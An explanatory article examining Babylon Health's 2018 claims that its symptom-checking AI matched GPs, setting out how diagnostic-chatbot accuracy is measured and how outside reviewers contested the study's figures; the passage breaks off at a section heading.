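# Disputed performance claims for diagnostic chatbots, and how to read claims that AI matches human experts

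## What does it mean to say a chatbot performs as well as a doctor?

A symptom checker is software that asks a person about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and triage is deciding how urgently the patient needs care, and where. Companies have offered symptom checkers as websites and phone apps for more than a decade, and people now also ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT about their symptoms. Some makers have published capability claims, which are public statements that an AI system can do a task at a stated level, such as "as accurately as a doctor". Independent reviewers have disputed several of these claims. The best-documented case is Babylon Health, a British company that in 2018 measured its software against the exam for general practitioners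 (GPs, the British term for family doctors).

England's National Health Service runs NHS 111, a telephone line for problems that are urgent but not emergencies. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reports that the line took over 1.27 million calls in September 2018, of which 13.2% ended with an ambulance, 58.7% with a referral to primary care and 13.8% with no referral. Health services have good reason to want software that sorts callers equally well, because it would save a great deal of staff time. If the software sorted them badly, it could under-triage or over-triage them. Under-triage is advice that is not urgent enough, such as telling someone having a heart attack to rest. Over-triage is advice that is too urgent, and it largely harms other people, who wait longer in a crowded emergency department.

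### From hand-built tools to language models

Most symptom checkers of the 2010s were hand-built. Doctors and engineers listed conditions and their symptoms, then wrote rules or probabilities linking them. In a rule-based tool, each answer determines the next question, as on a flow chart. A Bayesian tool starts with how common each condition is and adjusts its probability with each answer. Chest pain makes a heart attack more likely, for example, and being 19 makes it less likely. With either type, the user mostly picks from menus, the same answers produce the same advice, and the tool can never suggest a condition that nobody entered. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, attributes the limited effect of rule-based tools in poorer countries' clinics to rigid logic and heavy data entry.

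A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has no such table of conditions. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it learns medicine along with everything else. A person can describe an illness in ordinary words, and the model composes its questions as it goes. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Google's AMIE, which keeps a running list of suspected diagnoses and asks for information it still lacks.

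This flexibility makes language models harder to test. The same input can produce different outputs, and the training text, which developers often do not disclose, may already contain the test cases (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*). Small differences in wording can also change the advice. In one experiment, two people sent a chatbot very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

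### Exam-level and clinician-level claims

An exam-level claim reports a score on questions like those in medical licensing exams. A clinician-level claim is the stronger claim that the software gets results like those of practising doctors. Headlines easily turn the first into the second, and the British GP exam is a good example of how much the two claims differ.

That exam leads to Membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (MRCGP). Denney's *MRCGP Annual Report* for 2019–20 describes two of its parts. The Applied Knowledge Test (AKT) was a written paper of 200 questions, nearly all multiple choice. Clinical medicine made up 80% of them, and the rest covered research evidence and the legal and administrative side of practice. In the Clinical Skills Assessment (CSA), the candidate saw 13 patients, played by trained role-players, for ten minutes each. GP examiners marked how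 the candidate gathered information, managed the problem and dealt with the person. The pandemic halted the CSA in March 2020, and an online equivalent has since replaced it. Trainees must also satisfy their supervisors at work over several years. A program that does well on AKT-style questions has done one of the things a new GP has to do.

Human candidates who do well on one part of the exam tend to do moderately well on the other. Withnall's *MRCGP Annual Report covering 2024/25* gives a correlation of 0.50 between first-time candidates' scores on the simulated consultations and on the AKT, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Those candidates had all been through medical school and years of supervised work with patients, and there is no reason to assume that software's scores on the two parts would be even that closely related.

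The pass mark is the lowest score that the examiners accept, and the average candidate beats it. The RCGP's *April 2025 AKT feedback report* (2025) gives a pass mark of 144 out of 200 (72%) and a mean score of 154.49 (77.25%). The pass mark also changes with the difficulty of the paper. For July the RCGP (2025) reported a pass mark of 138, or 69%, and the RCGP's *October 2025 AKT feedback report* (2025) gives 109 out of 160, or 68%. A program that scored 70% on all three papers would have failed in April and passed in July and October. The candidates are trainees, some of them resitting after a failure, so beating their mean score does not show that a program knows more than GPs with years in practice.

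A claim that AI performs as well as a clinician needs a comparator, meaning the people or system the AI is tested against and the conditions under which those people work. Among the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, some compared the software with professionals' decisions about real patients, some with professionals working through test cases, and some with no one. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found that language models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons published up to September 2025, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had.

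### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Suppose two tools each work through ten vignettes, which are short written patient cases with a known diagnosis. Tool A names one condition per case and is right five times. Tool B lists five conditions per case in order of likelihood. It puts the right one first in four cases, second or third in three, and fourth or fifth in two, and leaves it out in one.

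Top-1 accuracy is how often the correct condition comes first, and top-3 accuracy is how often it comes among the first three. Recall is the share of correct conditions that appear in the list. Precision is the share of listed conditions that are correct. Suppose two tools, A and B, also give triage advice. Tool A gets the advice right eight times, but it tells two people with emergencies to book a GP appointment. Tool B gets it right six times and sends four people with minor complaints to hospital.

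| Measure | Tool A (one answer) | Tool B (five conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Top-3 accuracy | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Recall | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Precision | 5 of 10 (50%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Correct triage | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Under-triage | 2 cases | none |
| Over-triage | none | 4 cases |

Each maker could truthfully claim that its product is better. Tool B finds more of the right answers but also makes 41 wrong suggestions, which somebody then has to worry about or rule out. A tool that listed every disease in the textbook would reach 100% recall, just as one that sent everybody to hospital would never under-triage. Tool A has higher triage accuracy, but a cautious health service might well prefer Tool B because its mistakes are less dangerous.

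Published results vary just as much. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, reviewed ten studies of older symptom checkers and found top-1 accuracy between 19% and 38% and top-3 accuracy between 33% and 58%. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview model 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and included it somewhere in its list in 78.3%.

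Ten cases are also far too few for a reliable comparison. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a measured score, given the number of cases. The usual 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81% for Tool A's five out of ten and from about 12% to 74% for Tool B's four out of ten, so these top-1 scores don't show which tool is better. With 1,000 cases, a score of 50% would have an interval of roughly 47% to 53%. For the 143 journal cases, the score of 52% had an interval of 44% to 61%. Small samples are common: at least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 30 cases or participants. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were included, so adding more vignettes will not help if they are unlike real patients.

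### The ladder of evidence

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed testing medical AI in phases, as drugs are tested. The tests now in use progress roughly from exam questions to vignettes, role-played consultations, past patient records, tests with lay users, prospective studies and, finally, patient outcomes. Most research uses the earlier kinds. Of the 4,609 studies that Chen and colleagues counted, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,857 used simulated scenarios. The other 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

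An exam question supplies every relevant fact and usually lists the correct answer among several options. A high score is good evidence of medical knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model can apply that knowledge to a particular person. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found near-perfect recall of clinical guidelines but limited use of evidence for individual patients. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration add in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that developers may have tuned a model to the test.

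Vignettes remove the answer options, but someone has already questioned the patient and left out the irrelevant details. Invented vignettes tend to be tidier than real cases. Published ones are often puzzles, and a model may have read them in training. To check for this, Brodeur and colleagues compared their model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cutoff. It was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be chance.

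In a role-played consultation, the software has to ask for the information it needs. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 333 cases, and a language model played the patient in each. The best of 31 models diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but passed only 29.4% outright, because a pass also required every question and examination that the clinicians had marked as essential. This standard is severe, but it exposes lucky guesses. The simulated patients are the method's weak point. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human volunteers with simulated ones, the scores rose and were only weakly related to those of real people.

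Tests on past patient records use real cases, in which information is often incomplete or confusing. In 2026 *Science* published the final version of the 2024 study of o1-preview, which included 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Using triage notes, OpenAI's o1 model identified the diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected that the task was to offer a second opinion from text, without making live decisions or managing a patient. Records also contain only what a nurse or doctor thought to ask and write down.

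Lay users are people without medical training who use a tool for their own symptoms or while playing a patient. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group not assigned a chatbot did better than those who were. Chatbot users often left out important symptoms or did not take up a correct suggestion. Testing the models alone could not have revealed this gap, though its size may not carry over to other settings, because nobody in the study was actually ill and the models were older than those of late 2026.

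In a prospective study, planned in advance and run on patients as they arrived, Brodeur and colleagues had AMIE interview 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it in the top three in 75%. Blinded assessors found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's lists and those of the patients' own clinicians. But the clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and suggestions before the visit, so the two sets of lists were not independent. The clinicians' treatment plans were rated more practical and cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and anyone without access to a computer.

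Whether patients fare better is a separate question. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language-model assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Independent experts rated the assisted group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the assisted group's patients and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Serious harm is so rare in primary care that detecting a modest effect on it might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial compared clinicians with and without the assistant, so it did not measure how the software would perform in place of a doctor.

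## What did Babylon Health claim in 2018, and what had it tested?

On 27 June 2018, Babylon Health livestreamed a presentation from the Royal College of Physicians in London. Ali Parsa, the company's founder and chief executive, announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions of the kind that trainee GPs face in the MRCGP exam, where the average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. In its press release, *Babylon AI Achieves Equivalent Accuracy With Human Doctors in Global Healthcare First* (2018), the company made the broader claim that the AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians". Parsa, quoted in the release, compared it with "top-rated" clinicians.

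The release also gave results from a second test, in which the AI and seven doctors worked through 100 vignettes. The AI scored 80% for accuracy and the doctors between 64% and 94%. On the conditions that family doctors see most often, the AI scored 98% and the doctors between 52% and 99%. The AI's triage advice was safe in 97% of cases, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors.

Babylon was already working with the NHS. MobiHealthNews reported that in November 2017 it had launched GP at Hand, an app that let patients book appointments, see a GP by video and have a chatbot interpret their symptoms. Readers could easily take a claim about Babylon's AI as a claim about the chatbot that NHS patients were using.

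### The headlines and the GPs' reply

Most journalists led with the exam. *Forbes* ran the headline "This AI Just Beat Human Doctors On A Clinical Exam", which Stanford Medicine 25's *AI to Complement* later repeated. The *South China Morning Post* ran a news agency story about a "cyberdoctor" that did better than human GPs on tests. The BBC was more careful and attributed the claim to the company. An NHS library service excerpted the BBC story as *Babylon claims its chatbot beats GPs at medical exam* (2018).

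Some outlets also misreported the 72%. BloombergQuint correctly described it as the score that trainees needed to pass, but Health Business and the GP magazine *Pulse*, in *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is 'on par' with GPs*, gave it as the average mark of real doctors. The average candidate scores above the pass mark, so a program that also does may still score below the typical trainee.

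The Royal College of Physicians hosted the event, and Babylon's release named it as a collaborator. The college's president, Andrew Goddard, told the audience that AI was "the future" but that he would wait and see how quickly it arrived, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), a separate body that sets the exam, had issued a rebuke before the event began.

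Martin Marshall, the RCGP's vice chair, called Babylon's claims "dubious" and said that "no app or algorithm will be able to do what a GP does". He said GPs weigh a patient's physical, psychological and social circumstances, other illnesses and medicines, and rely on trust and sometimes on a gut feeling that something is wrong. ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'* reported his view that an app might pass an automated knowledge test, but that real cases do not always have clear-cut answers. In a statement quoted by MedCity News (2018), he also objected that Babylon had taken its questions from revision material, which did not necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam.

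Most of this concerned parts of a GP's work that Babylon had not tested, so it is little help in judging whether the 81% was sound. The point about revision material is relevant to the score, though, and Babylon's release supports it. According to a footnote in the release, the RCGP does not publish past papers, so the company used example questions from the RCGP and other public sources.

Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told MobiHealthNews that the RCGP was "completely off the mark" and had responded hours before the company published its paper. He said that the questions had the same format as the exam, that the 72% came from the RCGP's own figures, and that Babylon had never claimed an app could do what a GP does. Butt was right that the RCGP had replied to the announcement, not the study. But Babylon had compared its software's advice with that of top-rated clinicians, so it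 should have expected a doctors' organisation to read this as a claim about doctors' work.

### How the system worked

Babylon's software was a hand-built Bayesian tool, not a language model. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), released with the launch, outlines its design. A later version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), adds much of the detail.

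The core of the system is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Its three layers are risk factors, diseases and symptoms. Arrows run from risk factors to the diseases they make more likely, and from diseases to the symptoms they cause. Medical experts decided where the arrows should go. Most items are either present or absent, but a few, such as how long a symptom has lasted, take graded values.

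Babylon took the network's figures for the frequency of each disease and risk factor from published epidemiology, including the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how common illnesses are by age, sex and region. Its own epidemiologists and outside experts filled the gaps. Published figures for how often a given disease causes a given symptom are much harder to find, so Babylon asked several doctors to estimate them independently. This is a normal way to build such a model, but it means that much of the system's medical knowledge was informed guesses, and only testing could show how well they worked together.

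Some symptoms have a great many causes. If 20 diseases in the network can cause fever, a complete table would need a separate probability of fever for every combination of those diseases, which comes to more than a million entries. Babylon avoided this with a shortcut called noisy-OR, which assumes that each disease causes the symptom independently of the others. The network stores one probability per disease, and a patient lacks the symptom only if every disease they have fails to cause it:

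P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first of the patient's diseases causes the symptom, and so on. If one disease causes a cough in 60% of patients and another in 50%, a patient with both has a cough with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. The shortcut cannot represent two illnesses that hide or worsen each other's symptoms. Babylon's study did not test this weakness, because each test case had only one undiagnosed condition.

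The software also uses the network to select its questions. One of the study's vignettes describes a 35-year-old man who has been sneezing and has a stuffy nose, and the correct answer is hay fever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cold is twice as likely as hay fever. Asking about a runny nose would not help much, since both illnesses cause one. But if 70% of people with hay fever and only 5% of people with colds have itchy eyes, a "yes" to a question about itchy eyes makes hay fever seven times as likely as a cold. The software looks for questions whose answers do most to confirm or rule out a disease. It lists a condition for the user if the condition's probability and severity together pass a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives longer lists, with higher recall and lower precision.

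The system uses a separate calculation for triage. It can recommend an ambulance, the emergency department, a GP within six hours, a GP within a week, a pharmacy, or self-care. For each option, it multiplies the probability of each disease by the harm the patient would suffer if they had that disease and followed that advice, then adds the results. It also adds a penalty for the option itself, which is higher for urgent care to discourage over-triage. The system recommends the option with the lowest total.

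Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a patient has a 2% chance of a heart attack, staying at home with one counts as 1,000 points of harm, and calling an ambulance counts as 15. Staying at home then scores 20 points and the ambulance 15, so the system recommends the ambulance. At a 1% chance, staying at home scores only 10, so the system recommends that instead. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the harm values, which Babylon fitted to a mixture of simulated and real cases. As a safeguard, fixed rules override the calculation and assign a set action for certain "red-flag" combinations of symptoms.

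### The test against seven doctors

For the main experiment, Babylon hired temporary (locum) GPs to play the doctors. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, because the company valued accurate reading of the vignettes over the realism of a layperson. None of these GPs had helped to develop the model. Over four consecutive days, each "patient" took a vignette through separate consultations with the doctors present and with the software. The vignette gave an opening complaint, some facts to offer in reply to open questions, and others to reveal only if asked directly, so the doctors and the software both had to ask for information.

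Each of the 100 vignettes described a condition in the software's network. The network covered most conditions seen in British general practice but left out skin conditions, pregnancy-related conditions and children's illnesses, and every patient was at least 16. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions, so that the judge could not tell their answers from the machine's. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the doctors, since the right answer was always on the list, but may also have limited them, since they could not write a fuller answer.

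The paper's abstract calls the judge, Benjamin White of Harvard Medical School, independent, but its acknowledgements name him as one of two doctors who helped to write the vignettes. The other, Megan Mahoney of Stanford, is one of the paper's authors. White did not know whether a given list came from a doctor or the software.

Babylon's system completed all 100 cases. The seven doctors completed between 47 and 78 each, so they were measured on different and smaller sets.

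| Measure | Babylon's system | Average of the doctors | Range among the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |
| Lists rated "okay" or better by the judge | 83.0% | 90.4% | 78.2–97.9% |
| The same, rated by one Babylon GP | 52.0% | 84.0% | 76.9–93.8% |
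| The same, rated by another Babylon GP | 53.0% | 71.1% | 51.3–82.4% |

The 80% "accuracy" in the press release is recall, the share of cases in which the right condition appeared somewhere in the system's list. Six of the seven doctors had higher recall. The other found the right condition in 64.1% of cases, and without that doctor the doctors' average would have been about 87%. Babylon's system had higher precision than five of the seven. With 100 cases, a recall of 80% has a confidence interval of about 71% to 87%, which is too wide to show whether the software was slightly better or clearly worse than the average doctor in the study.

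The triage result was Babylon's best. Razzaki and colleagues counted advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum, and as appropriate if it fell within the judge's acceptable range. The software was therefore too cautious in seven cases out of 100 and not urgent enough, the more dangerous mistake, in three. The doctors, on average, were too cautious in about three and not urgent enough in about seven.

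However, the result depended partly on who set the acceptable range. When three of Babylon's own GPs each set it, the software remained safer than the average doctor every time, though in one case by less than one percentage point. Under two of the three GPs' ranges, its advice was less often appropriate than the average doctor's. The largest gap was 74.0% for the software against 83.5% for the doctors, which is hard to describe as the "minimal reduction" in the paper's abstract.

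Ratings of the lists varied even more. One of Babylon's GPs rated 48% of the software's lists as poor, against 16% of the doctors' lists. Razzaki and colleagues suspected that some raters disliked long lists, which is plausible, and the software's ratings improved markedly when they set it to produce shorter ones. But this setting also reduced recall, so the better ratings and the 80% recall come from different versions of the software.

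### Where the 81% came from

The exam score came from a much smaller exercise. Babylon used 15 vignettes from the RCGP's online self-test for GPs to represent the exam's written paper, the AKT. It used 36 from two commercial revision books to represent the role-played part, the CSA. It included only material about diagnosis, not questions about managing the illness. For the AKT cases, the testers gave the software all the information at once. For the CSA cases, they entered the main complaint and then supplied further facts only if the software asked for them.

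An answer counted as right if the correct condition was among the software's first three suggestions. By that measure, the software got 13 of the 15 AKT cases (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 CSA cases (75.0%) right. Neither the paper nor the press release explains how these results produced the 81% figure. Babylon may have averaged the two percentages, which gives 80.8%.

A plain average gives 15 written cases the same weight as 36 consultations. Pooling them gives 40 correct out of 51, or 78%, so the score is above the 72% pass mark by either method. The small number of cases matters more, because 40 out of 51 has a confidence interval of roughly 65% to 89%, and the pass mark is well inside that range.

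The three-guess rule makes a larger difference. Elsewhere in the study, the software attempted 30 vignettes from an earlier comparison of symptom checkers. It put the right condition in its top three 29 times (96.7%) but put it first only 21 times (70.0%). Three doctors who attempted the same cases averaged 90.3% and 75.3%, so the software did better than they did on the top-three measure but worse on first guesses. For the exam cases, Razzaki and colleagues give only the top-three figure. If the software's first-guess score on those cases was even ten points lower, it would have been below 72%. However, the software had to find the condition among everything in its network, while a candidate sitting a multiple-choice exam can see the possible answers.

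No doctor attempted the 51 exam cases. Babylon compared its chatbot's score on them with a pass mark that trainees had reached on different questions, under different marking rules. Babylon described that 72% pass mark in a press release footnote as the average for the CSA alone between 2012 and 2017, but in the paper as the average for the whole exam over five years.

If the footnote is right, the fair comparison would use the software's 75% score on the 36 CSA cases. Two fewer correct cases would have put it below the pass mark. Even then, the percentages measure different things. Candidates in the real CSA could earn up to 117 marks (Wakeford, 2017, *MRCGP Statistics 2016-2017*), and only some of those were for naming the likely illness.

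### What the paper conceded

Razzaki and colleagues were more cautious than the company's publicity. They write that the results do not show that the software could pass the whole exam, because the exam also tests many skills that they did not. In its press release, the company described the same exercise as "sitting the exam for the first time". Razzaki and colleagues refer in their conclusion to accuracy and safety "approaching" those of human doctors, while the company used "equivalent accuracy" in its headline. They also warn that results from invented cases do not translate directly into accuracy or safety with real patients, and call for larger studies in real settings.

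Both documents state that the product does not diagnose anyone. The paper uses "diagnosis" as shorthand for matching symptoms with conditions, according to its first footnote. The release has a similar note, which adds that the technology provides health information instead of a diagnosis "for regulatory reasons". That wording suggests the difference lay more in the product's legal status than in what it did. Many readers never saw the note. London Loves Business' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018) reprinted most of the release without its footnotes, and Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors* kept the footnote numbers but not the notes. Health Business reported that the new chatbot "makes a diagnosis itself".

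According to another footnote in the paper, Babylon had not yet released the model it tested. But the news agency story in the *South China Morning Post* described the chatbot that scored 81% as a key feature of GP at Hand. That week, no published evidence showed that the chatbot in the app performed as well as the one in the study.

The 98% for common conditions also looks weaker in the paper than in the release. It came from the same 100 vignettes, each weighted by how many people develop the condition in a year, rather than from a separate test on common illnesses. The weighting raised the software's recall from 80.0% to 97.9% and lowered one doctor's from 80.9% to 52.0%. Razzaki and colleagues attribute that drop mainly to a single vignette about a very common disease, which the doctor had missed, and warn that the weighted scores are highly sensitive to a few cases. The release gave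 both 98% and 52% without the warning.

The release also gave the doctors' average for safety, where the software beat it, but not for accuracy, where the software fell below it. For accuracy, it gave only the doctors' range of 64% to 94%, which made the software's 80% look about average. Someone who read only the release could not have known that the average doctor in the study found the right condition more often than the AI.

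A journal version of the study appeared in November 2020. Baker and colleagues report the same role-play results and add confidence intervals for the doctors' averages (75.6% to 92.3% for recall and 89.6% to 96.6% for safe triage), but not for the software's results. They describe the network and the triage calculation more fully, and they publish the vignettes, so outsiders can check the cases or try them on other tools. The abstract no longer says that the software's triage was safer than the doctors', only that its accuracy and safety were comparable, but the discussion still includes the stronger claim.

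The journal version omits the exam results, including the 15 AKT cases, the 36 CSA cases and the comparison with the pass mark, so the peer-reviewed study does not include the figure that led the 2018 announcement. Baker and colleagues do not explain the omission. They recommend testing such software in stages, from early observation in clinics to randomised trials and monitoring in routine use, citing a 2018 letter to *The Lancet* by three of Babylon's critics, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong.

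## What did outside reviewers object to, and did Babylon's replies hold?

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University, read Babylon's paper as soon as it came out and posted his objections on Twitter. He collected them in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018) on 29 June, two days after the launch. That November, he criticised the same study in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018), written with Hamish Fraser, a doctor and associate professor of medical science, and David Wong, a lecturer in health informatics. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, responded both times, first in writing to MobiHealthNews in June and then in a longer statement in November, which appears in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018).

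The exchange was polite. Coiera thought it "fantastic" that Babylon had published an evaluation at all, and Johri thanked the letter's authors. Much of their disagreement can be settled with arithmetic, because Babylon published each doctor's scores.

### Had the software seen the cases before?

Coiera described the study as a test on cases for which the software "has already been trained". He compared this to in-sample reporting, which means scoring a program on the data used to build it. A program can do well on that data and badly on new data, so this would have been a very serious flaw.

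Johri replied that the test vignettes were "fully unseen" and that nobody had used them to train, develop or adjust the model. The paper supports him. Razzaki and colleagues say that during development, medical experts wrote practice cases, the software attempted them, and doctors and scientists studied the ones it got wrong and revised the model. They say these practice cases were completely separate from the test cases. Outsiders can't check this, because Babylon published only the test cases, but there is no evidence against it, so Coiera's charge, as he worded it, does not hold.

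A milder version of this objection applies to the better ratings the software received with shorter lists. Babylon chose the shorter lists after seeing poor ratings on the same test cases, so the later ratings are weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

Coiera's objection to the choice of cases was stronger. Every vignette described a condition in the software's network, so the study tested Babylon "on what it knows", as he put it, and not on the full range of conditions users might have. Johri answered that the network covered most of the conditions seen in British general practice. That is probably true, but a person with a rash can still use an app that covers no skin conditions. If one user in ten had a condition missing from the network (an invented figure), software that found the right condition in 80% of the cases it covered would find it in only 72% of all cases. GPs would also do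 worse on unfamiliar conditions, but they could still diagnose some of them correctly.

Coiera also complained that Babylon had dropped exam questions outside its system's range, while the doctors could not drop cases they were bad at. He seems to have applied this complaint to the wrong test. Razzaki and colleagues report such exclusions for the 30 vignettes they took from a 2015 audit of symptom checkers, leaving out children's cases, skin cases and one of tetanus. For the exam, they say only that they used questions about diagnosis and left out those about managing illness.

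Johri replied that the 2015 audit had also tested each symptom checker only on relevant vignettes, and said the *Lancet* letter's appendix was wrong about this. The audit's method makes more sense for comparing symptom checkers with each other than for comparing them with doctors. Coiera suggested drawing cases at random from a wider pool and giving the same ones to the software and the GPs.

### Doctors in the role of patients

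Coiera suspected that the GPs who played the patients, some of them Babylon employees, might know how to present information in the way the software handled best. Johri replied that none of them had been on the team that developed or tested it. This is a reasonable answer, though it would have been easier to believe if Babylon had hired all the role-players from outside.

It does not deal with a larger problem that Coiera also raised. Somebody had to turn each written case into terms the software recognised, and a doctor doing this might make small clinical inferences. The software would then get credit for the doctor's knowledge. Johri said Babylon's system used language processing and a neural network to interpret what patients typed. That would reduce the translation needed, but a GP still chose the words.

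The study's hay fever vignette suggests how much this could matter. Its script states that the patient has no fever, chills or difficulty breathing, that his eyes can be red "with a little mucus", and that Benadryl, an antihistamine, makes him feel better. A GP reading from this script understands each question and has a clear answer ready. A man who really had hay fever might not mention his eyes, or might say he felt feverish without having taken his temperature. The clear answers also helped the seven doctors in the study, but a doctor can rephrase a question after a vague reply more easily than software with a fixed set of questions can.

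Babylon had used professional actors in its own 2016 evaluation, so it knew of another way to run the test. The *Lancet* letter made the same criticism. Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* reports that Fraser and colleagues wrote that the study did not show how the system would perform if patients entered the data, or with a larger randomised set of cases.

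Johri's only answer was that the experiment was "semi-naturalistic" and that further studies were needed. A later experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that the critics were right to worry, because chatbots did far worse when members of the public used them than when tested alone. That experiment tested a different kind of software, so it doesn't show how much worse Babylon's would have done. In the 2020 journal version, Baker and colleagues more or less accepted the objection and recommended that future studies assess both the algorithm and how people use the software.

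### Doctor B

One of Babylon's seven doctors, labelled Doctor B, found the right condition in 64.1% of cases, while the other six ranged from 80.9% to 93.8%. Coiera pointed out that Doctor B lowered the doctors' average, and that without Doctor B the doctors beat Babylon on every measure in the paper's main table of results.

He was right. The table below gives the averages with and without Doctor B, and does the same for the ratings and the triage results. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For Babylon that is 2 × 0.444 × 0.800 ÷ 1.244, or 57.1%.

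| Measure | Babylon | All seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.2% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| F1 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Lists rated "okay" or better: outside judge | 83.0% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Lists rated "okay" or better: Babylon GP 1 | 52.0% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Lists rated "okay" or better: Babylon GP 2 | 53.0% | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| Safe triage: outside judge | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
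| Safe triage: Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Safe triage: Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe triage: Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 89.1% |

The differences in precision and F1 are too small to matter much, but the software's shortfall in recall grows from about four percentage points to about seven.

Johri replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who regularly saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the software performed much like Doctors A and D. Both statements are true. Doctor A had 80.9% recall and 42.9% precision, and Doctor D had 84.3% and 38.1%. On F1, the software beat three of the remaining six doctors and lost to the other three, so it did resemble some working GPs. But Doctor A had the lowest recall of the six, and Doctor D tied for the second lowest. Babylon Health had told the public that its advice was on par with "top-rated" clinicians.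 The top-rated clinician in this experiment was Doctor C, with 93.8% recall and 53.5% precision, far above the software's results.

Coiera left out the worst performer, Doctor B, to show how much the comparison depended on one person. He did not propose this as the correct way to calculate the average, and dropping someone after seeing the results would be a bad one. Doctor B may not have been a poor diagnostician. When Razzaki and colleagues weighted each case by how common the condition is, Doctor B's recall rose to 86.5%, slightly above the doctors' weighted average of 85.3%, so Doctor B seems to have missed mostly rare conditions. Coiera also asked for the doctors' ages, experience and training. The 2018 paper did not give these, although Babylon's press release had called the doctors "highly-experienced". Baker and colleagues later put some details of the participants in a supplement.

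Coiera was also puzzled that the doctors saw between 47 and 78 cases each. The paper describes four rounds with up to four patients in each, which he took to mean that a doctor could see at most 16. Each role-player probably took a new vignette after seeing everyone and started again. This fits the totals, since the seven caseloads add up to 396 consultations, or almost exactly four doctors for each of the 100 vignettes.

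The same calculation largely removes another of his worries, that only the software might have seen the easy cases. If at most four doctors saw each vignette, then with 396 consultations, at most one vignette went unseen by doctors. However, the doctors saw different subsets of the vignettes, so each doctor's score depended partly on which cases they got, and the paper doesn't explain how Babylon allocated them. Coiera proposed giving every participant the same cases in a random order.

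### How far the judges disagreed

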